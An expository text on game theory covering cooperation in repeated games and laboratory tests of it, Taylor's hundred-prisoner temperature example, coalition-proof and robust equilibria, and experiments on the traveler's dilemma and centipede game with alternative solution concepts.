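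Cooperation can survive renegotiation if the punishment benefits the injured player. Suppose a player who defects must cooperate in the next round while the other player defects, after which both return to cooperating. If the offender refuses, the punishment moves to the following round. The injured player gets 5 in the punishment round, more than the 3 from forgiving at once, so has no reason to renegotiate. The offender gets 5 + 0 over the two rounds instead of 3 + 3δ, so a player has no incentive to defect if δ is at least 2/3. The offender accepts the punishment because refusing brings 1 now instead of 0 but delays the return to 3 by a round.

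The punishment in round 2 is the same as in tit-for-tat, but the offender does not retaliate, so the players don't get into an endless exchange of punishments.

So renegotiation undermines grim trigger but not cooperation, and it does not solve the problem of too many equilibria. Breitmoser (2013) notes in a footnote to *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* that the possibility of renegotiation shrinks the range of equilibrium outcomes only slightly.

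It is also unclear how far the objection to grim trigger goes. The objection assumes that an injured player will accept an apology whenever that raises their payoff from then on. But the injured player has a reason to refuse, since someone who has just defected and been forgiven may well do it again. Whether the refusal is believable depends, once again, on what players conclude from a surprising move.

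### Indefinite games in the laboratory

The theory does make one firm prediction, that experienced players will not cooperate if δ is too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium. Experimenters test this by using a random draw after each round to decide whether the game continues.

The first experiments gave only weak evidence that people cooperate more when another round is more likely. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, Roth and Murnighan found in 1978 that 19% of players cooperated in the first round when the chance of another round was 0.105, and 36% when it was 0.895. In the same researchers' 1983 experiment, players cooperated most when the chance was 0.5. But each person played only one repeated game under each set of conditions, and always against a programmed opponent.

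In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) had people play several games, each with a different partner. They cooperated 9% of the time in one-round games and 38% of the time when the chance of another round was 3/4. To test whether game length explained the difference, Dal Bó also ran sessions with a fixed number of rounds, equal to the average length of the games with a random ending. People cooperated less in these sessions, even in the first round.

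A finer test used two sets of payoffs with a 1/2 chance of another round. In both games, a lone defector got 100 points and a lone cooperator got 10. In the first, mutual cooperation gave each player 65 points and mutual defection gave 35, so cooperation could be an equilibrium only if δ was at least 35/65, or 0.54. In the second, these payoffs were 75 and 45, and the threshold was 25/55, or 0.45. Both players cooperated almost 19% of the time in the second game, where cooperation could be an equilibrium, and less than 3% in the first, where it could not. The equilibrium condition therefore had a clear effect, though 19% is far from full cooperation.

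Other comparisons with fixed-length games are less clear. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey mentions a 2015 experiment by Lugovskyy and colleagues in which people did not contribute more to a public good when the ending was random.

### How many cooperators it takes

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, gave people much more practice. Each of their 266 New York University students played between 23 and 77 repeated games with changing partners. In each round, a lone defector got 50, a lone cooperator 12, and two defectors 25 each. The researchers varied the payoff for mutual cooperation and the chance of another round.

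The equilibrium condition leaves out something that matters to a player who is unsure of the other. The threshold depends on what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, but not on what a player loses by cooperating with a defector. To include the loss, suppose as before that the other player uses either grim trigger or constant defection. The share of grim players at which the two strategies earn the same is given by the formula for the game with a known last round, with the number of rounds H replaced by the average number:

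p = ℓ / ((H − 1) + ℓ − g), where H = 1/(1 − δ).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, g (the gain from defecting against a cooperator) is 1 and ℓ (the loss from cooperating with a defector) is 0.5. When δ is 1/2, cooperating is worthwhile only for a player who is certain that the other plays grim trigger. A 20% chance that the other does so is enough when δ is 3/4, and a 6% chance is enough when δ is 0.9.

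| Chance of another round | Payoff for mutual cooperation | Smallest δ at which cooperation can be an equilibrium | Share of grim players needed | Cooperation in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 0.72 | not worthwhile at any share | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.40 | 72% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.08 | 38% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.72 | 81% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.40 | 27% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.08 | 16% | 85% |

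Cooperation can be an equilibrium in every row except the first, yet the cooperation rates in those five rows range from 19% to 85%. The rates follow the share needed much more closely, although the rows where that share is 72% and 81% are in the wrong order.

The differences widened as players gained experience. When cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell from 29% early in the session to about 6% after more than 100 rounds. When it could be an equilibrium but was the better choice only if more than half the other players were grim, it fell from 31% to 22%. When fewer than half had to be grim, it rose from 47% to 71%. Game theorists call cooperation risk dominant in the last case, because it is the better choice for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to use either strategy. With the standard payoffs, this requires a δ of at least 0.6.

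The survey pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 people and 157,170 choices, and found the same pattern. In the seventh repeated game, 14% of people cooperated in round 1 when cooperation could not be an equilibrium and 49% when it could. In one set of games, the chance of another round was 3/4, well above the threshold of 1/2, but a lone cooperator lost eight times as much as each player gained when both cooperated instead of defecting. Cooperating was worthwhile in those games only if at least 80% of the others played grim, and very few people cooperated.

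Even risk dominance does not guarantee cooperation. In some games where it held, most people still defected, and cooperation rates were high only when cooperating was worthwhile even if a small share of players used the grim strategy. Other measures of how favourable a game is to cooperation predict it about as well, and they are too closely correlated in the existing data to tell which is best.

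These results count against the assumption that players will find the best equilibrium available. They partly support the view that past play determines which equilibrium players reach. People were 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though they were usually now playing someone else. They also cooperated more after a long game than after a short one. In the 2011 experiment, cooperation ended higher than it began in seven of the 15 sessions in which it could be an equilibrium, and lower in the other eight. But the payoffs and the chance of another round also made some outcomes far more likely than others.

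### The strategies people use

According to the survey, most play fits one of three strategies: constant defection, grim trigger and tit-for-tat. In one experiment, people chose complete strategies in advance. When the chance of another round was 3/4 and mutual cooperation paid 48, 35% chose grim trigger, 30% tit-for-tat and 12% constant defection.

Many people therefore use tit-for-tat, which is not subgame perfect when both players adopt it. With those payoffs, if one tit-for-tat player defected once, the other would average about 34 a round by retaliating and 48 by ignoring the defection. Subgame perfection is supposed to improve on Nash equilibrium by excluding such punishments, but here it is a worse guide to what people choose.

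Breitmoser reads the evidence differently. Reanalysing about 37,000 decisions from four experiments, he found that people cooperated about 90% of the time after both had cooperated and 10% of the time after both had defected. After only one had cooperated, the cooperator and the defector each cooperated about 30% of the time in the next round. This looks more like a mixed strategy than tit-for-tat, in which the defector would cooperate next and the other player would defect.

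Breitmoser also proved that an equilibrium of this kind exists, and withstands small disturbances to payoffs and lapses of memory, exactly when δ is above the threshold for risk dominance. If he is right, a suitable refinement of Nash equilibrium predicts when people start to cooperate. In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette reject a later version of his claim about mixing, because five fixed strategies account perfectly for the large majority of behaviour in the pooled data. Both sides may be partly right, since a group whose members use different fixed strategies can look on average as if everyone were randomising.

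## One hundred dials and one temperature: a terrible equilibrium whose threats are credible

Repeating a game can leave everyone far worse off than playing it once. In 2023 the researcher Jessica Taylor published an extreme example, a dialogue about a hundred prisoners who keep themselves at 99 degrees Celsius although all of them would prefer 30.

Each prisoner has a dial that runs from 30 to 100. In each ten-second round, the temperature is the average of the hundred dials, and each prisoner's payoff is minus the temperature. The heat does no lasting damage, so nobody dies and leaves the game. Turning a dial down by one degree lowers the temperature by a hundredth of a degree, whatever the others do. If the prisoners played only one round, they would therefore all choose 30, which is the only equilibrium of that game.

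Now suppose they play forever and everyone always chooses the required setting, which starts at 99. If anyone sets a dial below it, the next round's required setting is 100, and otherwise it is 99. Because everyone follows this rule, the temperature stays at 99.

### Turning down one dial

Suppose one person turns to 30 for a single round and then goes back to following the rule.

| Required setting | Temperature if all comply | Temperature if one person sets 30 | Effect on the next round |
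|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99 | 98.31 | 100 instead of 99 |
| 100 | 100 | 99.30 | 100 instead of 99 |

Turning down the dial in a normal round lowers the temperature by 0.69 degrees now and raises it by 1 degree in the next round, so it does not help this person if δ is at least 0.69. In a punishing round, the immediate drop is 0.70 degrees and the later rise is again 1, so it does not help if δ is at least 0.70. In a game with discounting, if no single departure helps after any history of play, no series of departures does either, so longer departures need no separate check. For example, someone who sets 30 forever gets 98.31 degrees once and then 99.3 in every later round, instead of 99 in every round.

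The rule is therefore a subgame perfect equilibrium when δ is at least 0.7, and few people would discount the next ten seconds by as much as 30%. Requiring credible threats removed the bad equilibrium of the entry game, but it does not remove this one, because the prisoners would carry out the punishment to avoid another round of it.

Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem does not cover this game, because the prisoners always get identical payoffs and cannot reward each punisher separately. The arithmetic is still enough to prove that the threats are credible. Patient prisoners could hold the temperature anywhere up to 99.3 in the same way by changing the normal setting. The minmax level is 99.3 because that is the highest temperature the other 99 can impose on someone who sets 30.

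Whether the threats are credible depends on the rule. *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”*, a post that restates Taylor's example, uses a rule under which everyone sets 100 forever after any departure. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it isn't subgame perfect, because after a departure the others will set 100 whatever anyone does, so each punisher would do better to set 30. The threats are empty only in this version, though some readers concluded that they are empty in Taylor's example too. It also matters that no round is known to be the last. In a known last round everyone would choose 30, and by backward induction they would choose it in every earlier round too.

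### Why punish someone who is helping?

Many readers objected that nobody would punish a person for cooling the room, because that person, unlike a thief, has done everyone a favour.

The prisoners have no grievance, as the objection notes, but they don't need one to punish. Each sets the dial to 100 in a punishing round because each expects the others to do so and expects another such round if anyone doesn't. Given those expectations, setting 100 is the best response. One reader asked where the idea of a required setting comes from. It doesn't come from the payoffs. The equilibrium condition implies only that if the prisoners already share these expectations, none has a reason to abandon them alone.

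A subtler version of the objection is that the threat could weaken without anyone noticing. A prisoner who always sets 99, even in punishing rounds, does as well as everyone else as long as nobody deviates, so people could drift into this habit. Once about thirty had done so, someone who switched to 30 permanently would gain in the first round and face at most 99 degrees in later ones.

Rare accidents would stop this drift. If dials occasionally slip, punishment rounds happen, and a prisoner who stays at 99 in one of them saves 0.01 degrees and brings on another round at 100. But frequent accidents would destroy the equilibrium. If another dial slips in the same round, the next round will be at 100 anyway, so a prisoner who turns to 30 brings on no extra punishment. The threat therefore works only if the chance that none of the other 99 dials slips is at least about 0.7. However patient the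 prisoners are, it fails once each dial slips more than about once in 280 rounds, or 47 minutes.

### A prisoner who won't give in

Another objection is that when someone departs from the equilibrium, the others should learn from it. This resembles Binmore's objection to backward induction. In Taylor's dialogue, the character defending the example concedes that this is a limitation of Nash equilibrium.

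The problem is serious here. *Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, another reply to Taylor, points out that a single stubborn person is enough to trigger the whole penalty. If the others expect that person to stay at 30, they expect punishment in every round. Any of them can then turn to 30 and lower the temperature by 0.7 degrees without adding to the punishment, so they all do.

Holding out alone also makes a prisoner only 0.3 degrees a round worse off, while everyone coming down to 30 would make that prisoner 69 degrees a round better off. One round at 30 makes up for 230 rounds of waiting, so a patient person should hold out unless the others are almost certain never to follow. As with constant defection in the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium strategy is good advice only for someone who is nearly sure what the others will do.

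The same post shows that a less harsh rule can be sturdier. Suppose the required setting starts at 89 and rises by one degree, up to 100, for each person who departed from it in the previous round. If ten people always set 30, the other ninety set 99, and the temperature is 92.1. An eleventh person who turned to 30 for one round would lower the temperature by 0.69 and then raise it by 0.9 in the next round, so the remaining prisoners still have a reason to comply. A rule of this kind can withstand nearly thirty people who always set 30.

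A commenter on *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* simulated players who chose among four strategies: always 30, always 100, the terrible equilibrium, and random settings. The players mostly kept their current strategy but sometimes switched, favouring strategies that had done well. In all ten runs, everyone ended up at 30 within 10,000 steps. The players started with random strategies, so this is some evidence that a group would not arrive at 99 by trial and error, but not evidence about whether a group already at 99 would stay there.

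### Two dials at once

The strongest objection is that two people can break the equilibrium together. If both turn to 30 in a normal round, the temperature falls by 1.38 degrees, and the penalty in the next round is still only 1 degree, so they gain at every δ. If both stay at 30, the temperature is 98.6 in every later round, which is still below 99.

The Nash condition covers only departures by one player, so this does not contradict the earlier proof, but it does make the equilibrium at 99 look fragile. If k people stay at 30 while everyone else sets 100, the temperature is 100 − 0.7k. The worst equilibria are again the easiest to escape, since two people are enough to bring the temperature below 99 and three to bring it below 98, while getting below 65 takes a majority of 51.

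In 1959 Aumann proposed strong Nash equilibrium for such cases. It requires that no group of players, of any size, can all do better by changing strategies together while the others keep to theirs. Everyone always choosing 30 passes this test, since nobody could do better, and the equilibrium at 99 fails it. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer made this point in a comment listed in *All of conitzer's Comments + Replies*. But defining a stricter concept doesn't make players coordinate, and Conitzer went on to ask whether choosing one is a real reassurance or only wishful thinking.

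Strong Nash equilibrium is also too strict in other games. Moreno and Wooders (1996) explain in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* that the one-shot prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium, because both players would gain by switching together from defection to cooperation. But each would then gain by defecting again, so the joint switch is not a credible threat to mutual defection.

Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, dealt with this by counting only self-enforcing departures. A group's departure is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it would want to make a further self-enforcing departure. By this definition, mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma played once is coalition-proof.

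Two prisoners can gain by leaving the equilibrium at 99 together. Suppose they agree to turn their dials to 30 for one round. If one of them does so, the next round will be at 100 whatever the other does, so the other lowers the temperature by 0.69 degrees by keeping the agreement and loses nothing. Neither has a reason to cheat. But the pair needs a way to make the agreement, and Taylor's prisoners sit in separate cages where they may be able to communicate only through their dials.

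### Splitting a coalition

Two prisoners can keep to a joint deviation because they share the same outcomes. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2019) studies repeated games in which groups can deviate together at any point but must expect later play to follow the convention everyone already understood. When the players' interests are identical, as they are with the dials, only the best outcome for everyone can be sustained. But if their interests differ even slightly and they are patient, almost every payoff that the folk theorem allows can be sustained again.

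This is because players can then aim a punishment at one member of the group. In Ali and Liu's example, Ann, Bella and Carol decide each month which two of them will share a room. Bella gets 3 with Carol, 2 with Ann and 1 alone. Carol gets 3 with Ann, 2 with Bella and 1 alone. If Ann and Bella share every month, Bella and Carol would both gain this month by moving in together.

The threat that Ann and Carol will share from the next month on prevents it. Bella would then average 3(1 − δ) + δ, which is no more than the 2 she has now if δ is at least 1/2. Carol would be delighted, but she cannot move in with Bella unless Bella agrees. One of Taylor's readers suggested a similar change to the prison, letting prisoners accept a small loss to inflict a large one on a person they choose. They could then punish each of two rebels separately, so an agreement between the two would no longer be enough.

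### Resilience and immunity

Halpern uses k-resilience, a concept between Nash equilibrium and strong Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium is k-resilient if no group of up to k players can gain by deviating together. Every Nash equilibrium is 1-resilient, but the one at 99 degrees is not 2-resilient.

Players who deviate together can also hurt everyone else. In one of Halpern's games, each of n players picks 0 or 1. If all pick 0, each gets 1. If exactly two pick 1, those two get 2 each and the others get nothing. In every other case, nobody gets anything. All picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium, but any two players can gain by switching to 1 together, which leaves the others with nothing.

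Resilience protects against players who deviate for gain, but not against those who deviate by mistake, because their computer fails, or because they want something nobody anticipated. Halpern illustrates this with a group at a bargaining table. If everyone stays, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Staying is k-resilient for every k, because 2 is the highest payoff in the game. But if one of a hundred people leaves for any reason, the other 99 get nothing.

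Halpern and several colleagues therefore defined a second property in 2006. A set of strategies is t-immune if no player who follows their assigned strategy ends up worse off when up to t others deviate. Everyone staying at the table is not even 1-immune. In Taylor's prison, no group could gain by leaving the equilibrium in which everyone always chooses 30, but it isn't 1-immune either, because one person who turned their dial to 100 would make the prison 0.7 degrees hotter for everyone.

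### Equilibria that may not exist

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, but equilibria that meet the stricter concepts don't always exist. Halpern calls an equilibrium (k, t)-robust if it is both k-resilient and t-immune. A Nash equilibrium is (1, 0)-robust, and for any more demanding k and t, some games have no (k, t)-robust equilibrium.

A game can also have no coalition-proof equilibrium. In a three-player version of matching pennies that Moreno and Wooders describe, players 1 and 2 each win 1 if all three coins match, and player 3 loses 2. Otherwise player 3 wins 2 and the other two lose 1 each. In one Nash equilibrium, players 1 and 2 show heads and player 3 shows tails, but players 1 and 2 would each get 1 instead of −1 if they both switched to tails. The equilibrium with heads and tails reversed fails in the same way. In the only other equilibrium, all three toss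 their coins, and players 1 and 2 each get −1/2 on average, but they would average 0 if they agreed to show heads.

Moreno and Wooders allow players 1 and 2 to toss a single coin and both copy the result. If player 3 also picks at random, no group can gain by deviating. The three-player game then has a coalition-proof equilibrium, but some games have none even with shared randomness.

Strong equilibria are rarer still. Braggion, Gatti and colleagues (2015) prove in *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* that only a negligible fraction of games have a strong equilibrium in which any player randomises. In two-player games, such an equilibrium requires the payoffs from all the outcomes the players might reach to lie on a straight line, so that none of these outcomes is better for both players than another. This is a serious limitation because Nash's existence proof depends on mixed strategies.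 They also report the common criticism that the concept assumes unlimited private communication.

Halpern's robust equilibria are easier to find when players have a trusted mediator. For example, a general may need to send an order to attack or retreat to soldiers, some of whom may be traitors. With a mediator the problem is trivial, because the general tells the mediator and the mediator tells everyone. Without one, players can get the same result by talking among themselves if there are more than 3k + 3t of them, where k is the number of selfish schemers and t the number of faulty players they must withstand. Withstanding one of each therefore takes at least seven players.

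### Norms that punish people who don't punish

Taylor's example shows that a lasting norm need not benefit anybody. All hundred prisoners are worse off under theirs. It persists because anyone who fails to punish is also punished, which readers compared to real norms. One mentioned honour killings, which parents commit partly because they expect punishment if they refuse.

The writer Scott Alexander imagined a harsher case, a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day. All citizens must unite to kill anyone who disobeys, speaks against the rules or fails to enforce them. Because the punishment targets individuals, two rebels would gain nothing by acting together, and the ban on speaking makes it hard for a larger group to form. The dials example has neither feature, so the prisoners' norm is much easier to break.

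The example does not explain how such norms begin. One reader argued that even the worst tyranny starts with people who believe in it, and that a norm may also survive because it marks who belongs to the group or because people have grown used to it. Taylor's prisoners have none of these reasons to follow their norm, so the example proves that a norm could last without such reasons, but not that any real norm does.

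It also doesn't show that punishment is useless. One of Taylor's characters argues that it is, because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium of the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, so adding a harsher move only makes worse equilibria possible. That is true for patient players. But suppose there is a third move, punish, that gives each player −3 when both use it, and that after any departure both players punish for one round and then cooperate again. A player who defects gains 2 now and loses 6 in the next round, so cooperation holds if δ is at least 1/3. A player who refuses to punish gains 1 and also loses 6, so the threat is credible. Grim trigger needs a δ of at least 1/2, so the harsher move makes cooperation possible for players with a δ between 1/3 and 1/2.

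## The traveler's dilemma and the centipede game: one equilibrium, far from what people do

Taylor's prisoners need future rounds in which to punish one another, and 99 degrees is only one of their many equilibria. Two people play the traveler's dilemma just once, and its only equilibrium leaves them with almost nothing.

An airline has damaged two travelers' identical luggage and offers compensation. Without conferring, each claims a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims match, both travelers get that amount. Otherwise, the traveler with the lower claim gets that claim plus $2, and the other gets the lower claim minus $2. If they claim $80 and $90, the first gets $82 and the second gets $78.

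The economist Kaushik Basu devised the traveler's dilemma in 1994, partly to challenge economists' narrow view of rational behaviour, as he explains in Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma*.

### How undercutting leads to 2

If both travelers claim 100, either could get 101 by claiming 99 instead. If both claim 99, either could get 100 by claiming 98. The same holds for every pair of equal claims down to 3. Both claiming 2 is an equilibrium, because neither can go lower and a traveler who alone claimed more would get 0. Unequal claims are never an equilibrium, because the traveler with the higher claim would get more by matching the lower one.

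Allowing the travelers to randomise adds no other equilibria. Let k be the highest claim that either traveler ever makes in an equilibrium, and suppose k is more than 2. The traveler who sometimes claims k could claim k − 1 instead, which earns more if the other claims k or k − 1 and the same if the other claims less. If the other never claims k or k − 1, the traveler claiming k would gain by matching the other's highest claim. That traveler can gain in both cases, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 2.

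The argument works for any bonus and penalty R greater than 1. Undercutting a matching claim by 1 gains R − 1, and the equilibrium condition depends only on whether that gain is positive, not on its size. A claim of 2 is also the only one consistent with common knowledge of rationality, so the difficulty can't come from players expecting different equilibria.

The equilibrium is weaker advice here than in a single prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is better whatever the other player does. Vecon Lab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game* (2014), a University of Virginia page on running the game in class, points out that the best claim depends on what you expect the other person to claim. A traveler who claims 2 gets at most 4. Claiming 97 earns at most 3 less than claiming 2, and earns 95 more if the other traveler claims 98 or more. Even a 4% chance of such a claim makes 97 a better choice than 2.

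### What people claim

Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, ran the game with 50 students from economics classes at the University of Virginia. Students could claim between 180 and 300 cents. Each played once with an R of 180 and once with an R of 5, with other games in between, and the order alternated between sessions.

In both versions, the Nash equilibrium is for both players to claim 180. With the large penalty, close to 80% claimed 180, and the average claim was 201. With the small penalty, about the same share claimed the maximum or close to it, and the average was 280.

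Experience does not remove the difference. In an experiment that Capra and colleagues published in 1999, people played repeatedly with changing partners and could claim from 80 to 200. According to Goeree and Holt, the average claim with an R of 5 rose from about 180 in the first round to 196 in the fifth, away from the equilibrium of 80. With an R of 80, the average over the last three rounds was 81.

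Few experts play the equilibrium either. *Iterated Regret Minimization* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) describes a contest that Becker, Carter and Naeve held among members of the Game Theory Society, with claims from 2 to 100 and an R of 2. Of the 45 people who submitted a single number, 38 claimed 90 or more and only 3 claimed 2, the equilibrium. When the organisers matched every entry against every other, 97 did best, averaging $85.09, and 2 did worst, averaging $3.92.

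### Other games with two versions

Goeree and Holt ran the traveler's dilemma and nine other games in two versions each. Behaviour fit the theory in one version but not in the other, which had different payoffs. In one of the other nine games, two players each choose an effort from 110 to 170, and each gets the lower of the two efforts minus the cost of their own. Any common effort is an equilibrium as long as a unit of effort costs less than 1. Most players chose the highest effort when a unit cost 0.1 and the lowest when it cost 0.9.

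In another game, which resembles the entry game, the second player can punish the first at some cost. When punishing cost 40 cents, 88% of first players went ahead despite the threat, as subgame perfection predicts. When it cost 2 cents, about a third of the 25 first players backed down, a third went ahead and were punished, and a third went ahead unpunished. In a bargaining game where backward induction predicts an opening demand of $3.00, the average was $2.83. When a rule change raised the prediction to $4.50, the average rose only to $3.38.

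In these results, as in the traveler's dilemma, people respond to the size of a payoff difference, while the Nash condition uses only its sign. The threat that costs 2 cents to carry out is no more credible in theory than the one that costs 40 cents, but it is much riskier to ignore.

### The centipede game

In the centipede game, which Rosenthal introduced in 1981, two players take turns. At each turn a player can end the game by taking the larger share of a pot, or pass, which makes the pot grow. A player does better by ending the game now than by passing and having the other end it next, but both do better if each passes once.

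McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) ran the standard experiment. The pot starts as two piles of 40 and 10 cents, and both double with every pass. The table shows the four-move version, which participants played 281 times in total, each with a new partner every time.

| Game ends when | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 | 7% |
| Player 2 takes at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 | 36% |
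| Player 1 takes at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 | 37% |
| Player 2 takes at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 | 15% |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 | 5% |

By backward induction, player 2 would take at move 4, so player 1 should take at move 3, and so on back to move 1. In every Nash equilibrium, player 1 takes 40 cents on the first move. Across all versions, including one with six moves and one with larger payoffs, player 1 took on the first move in only 37 of 662 games.

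Player 1 was right not to take the pot immediately. After player 1 passed, player 2 took it about 38% of the time, so a player 1 who passed once and then took the pot at move 3 would have averaged about $1.06, compared with 40 cents from the equilibrium strategy of taking it immediately.

The last move is harder to explain. Player 2 chooses between $3.20 and $1.60, with no later moves to think about, yet about a quarter of those who got that far passed and took the $1.60. Some may have made a mistake, and others may have wanted player 1 to have $6.40. McKelvey and Palfrey estimated that having about 5% altruists among the players could explain much of the rest of the data too, as in the reputation model of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

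### Chess players

Perhaps people pass because they can't reason back from the end. Chess players practise looking ahead, so Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) recruited highly ranked ones to play the centipede game. 69% took the pot at the first move, including every grandmaster. In a second experiment, students who played against chess players came much closer to the equilibrium than students who played each other. The students hadn't become better at reasoning, so what they expected of their opponents must have mattered.

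Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011) found the opposite with another group of strong chess players, who almost never took the pot at the first move. They also had their players play Race to 100, in which two people take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player who brings the total to 90 can win whatever the opponent does, and the same reasoning leads back to 80, 70 and so on. The many chess players who solved this game were no more likely than the others to take the pot early in the centipede game.

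The two results for chess players conflict, and the difference between 69% and almost none is too large to be chance. Levitt and colleagues' comparison is more useful for the theory because it separates the ability to use backward induction from beliefs about the opponent. A player can follow backward induction in Race to 100 without any view about the opponent, but taking at once in the centipede game is best only for someone fairly sure that the other player will take next.

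### Players who make mistakes

In a reply to readers in Scientific American, Basu writes that people's intuition about the traveler's dilemma is right and that "a better logic" is still needed to explain it. He expects game theorists to abandon the assumption of common knowledge of rationality, as mathematicians abandoned the set of all sets. Game theorists have proposed several replacements.

McKelvey and Palfrey proposed quantal response equilibrium in 1995. Its players make errors, and they make costly errors less often. In the usual version, a player chooses strategy s with probability

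P(s) = exp(λU(s)) / Σ exp(λU(s′)),

where U(s) is the average payoff from s, the sum runs over all the player's strategies s′, and λ measures precision. When λ is 0, players choose at random, and as λ grows they get closer to always choosing the best strategy. U(s) depends on how the others play, and they make errors by the same formula, so everyone's probabilities have to fit together. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of probabilities that do.

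If λ is 0.1 for each cent of payoff in Goeree and Holt's traveler's dilemma, the formula gives very different results for small and large values of R. Against someone who claims 300, a claim of 299 earns 4 cents more than a claim of 300 when R is 5, and is only about 1.5 times as likely. When R is 180, it earns 179 cents more and is about 60 million times as likely. Players therefore undercut each other down to the minimum claim of 180 when R is large, but the incentive is too weak to overcome the noise in their choices when R is small. Goeree and Holt report that the claims in the last five rounds of the 1999 experiment were close to such an equilibrium.

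The formula does less well on another of their pairs. In a version of matching pennies, Row chooses top or bottom and Column chooses left or right. Row gets 80 cents at top-left and bottom-right and 40 otherwise. Column gets 40 when Row gets 80, and 80 when Row gets 40. Goeree and Holt then raised Row's payoff at top-left to 320. In equilibrium, Row's mix has to keep Column indifferent between left and right. Column's payoffs haven't changed, so Row should still choose top half the time, but 96% of Row players chose top. Column should choose right seven times in eight, and 84% of Column players did.

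Quantal response equilibrium correctly predicts the direction of the change, because top is now much more attractive to Row. But if players care only about the money, it predicts that Row chooses top at most about 85% of the time, whatever the value of λ. A higher λ makes Column choose right more often, which removes Row's reason to choose top.

The formula also has a free parameter, λ, which researchers estimate from the behaviour they want to explain. Capraro (2013), in *A Solution Concept for Games with Altruism and Cooperation*, objects that such a theory cannot predict anything until someone has run the experiment. Capraro also objects that multiplying every payoff by ten changes the predictions, though in standard theory it only changes the unit of measurement. This objection seems less damaging, because people probably do take more care when more money is at stake.

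The choice of formula also acts as a parameter. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok proved in 2008 that if the errors may follow any distribution, a quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any single game. The theory therefore makes testable predictions only if researchers fix the form of the errors in advance and use the same form across games.

### Players who think a few steps ahead

Level-k reasoning drops the requirement that players' beliefs about each other be correct. A level-0 player chooses without thinking, usually at random. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level 1, and so on. In an experiment by Rosemarie Nagel (1995), people guessed numbers from 0 to 100, trying to match two thirds of the average guess. In the only equilibrium, everyone guesses 0, but many guesses clustered near 33 and 22, the level-1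 and level-2 guesses if level-0 guesses average 50.

In the traveler's dilemma with claims from 2 to 100 and an R of 2, suppose level-0 players pick every claim equally often. Raising your claim from m to m + 1 loses 2 if the other player claims m, loses 1 if they claim m + 1, and gains 1 against each of the 99 − m higher claims. The net effect is positive when m is below 96 and zero when m is 96, so level-1 players claim 96 or 97. Each further level claims about one dollar less, so reaching 2 would take more than ninety levels.

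The same calculation for Goeree and Holt's game gives a level 1 claim of 290 or 291 when R is 5, and of 180 when R is 180. One step of reasoning is therefore enough to explain both results.

This success depends on what level-0 players are assumed to do. If they always claimed 300, level 1 would claim 299 and level 2 would claim 298, whatever the penalty, and the theory would fail to predict the large-penalty result. Researchers also have to estimate how many people are at each level. Capraro reports that Wright and Leyton-Brown compared several such models and found that one combining levels with quantal errors predicted behaviour best, but this combined model has the free parameters of both.

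### Minimizing regret

Halpern and Pass start from a player who has no idea what the other will do. The player's regret is the gap between what they got and the most they could have got, given what the other player did. The player chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage and the economist Jürg Niehans proposed separately around 1950.

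Suppose R is 2 and the other traveler claims c. If c is more than 2, your best claim is c − 1, which pays c + 1.

- If you claimed more than c, you got c − 2, so your regret is 3.
- If you claimed exactly c, your regret is 1.
- If you claimed less than c, you got m + 2, so your regret is c − m − 1. This is largest when the other claims 100, and then it is 99 − m.

The largest possible regret is 3 for any claim of 96 or more. It is 4 for a claim of 95 and keeps growing as the claim falls, reaching 97 for a claim of 2. The first round of deletion therefore leaves the claims from 96 to 100.

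Now suppose both travelers choose only among those five. The table gives your regret for each pair of claims.

| Your claim | Other claims 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 100 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 97 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 98 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 99 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 100 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The second round leaves only 97, the claim that did best in the game theorists' contest. The surviving claim also depends on the penalty, R. With whole-number claims up to 200, it is 201 − 2R, as long as R is not too large. The table compares this prediction with the average claims in the last three rounds of the 1999 experiment.

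| R | Average claim | Claim that survives regret minimization | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 195 | 191 | 80 |
| 10 | 186 | 181 | 80 |
| 20 | 119 | 161 | 80 |
| 25 | 138 | 151 | 80 |
| 50 | 85 | 101 | 80 |
| 80 | 81 | 81 | 80 |

The fit is good for a method with no parameter to estimate, though the prediction is far off at an R of 20. Halpern and Pass recommend the method mainly for intelligent people playing a game for the first time, and these players had practised. The surviving claim is nearly always one of level 1's best claims, so results from the traveler's dilemma can't distinguish the two theories.

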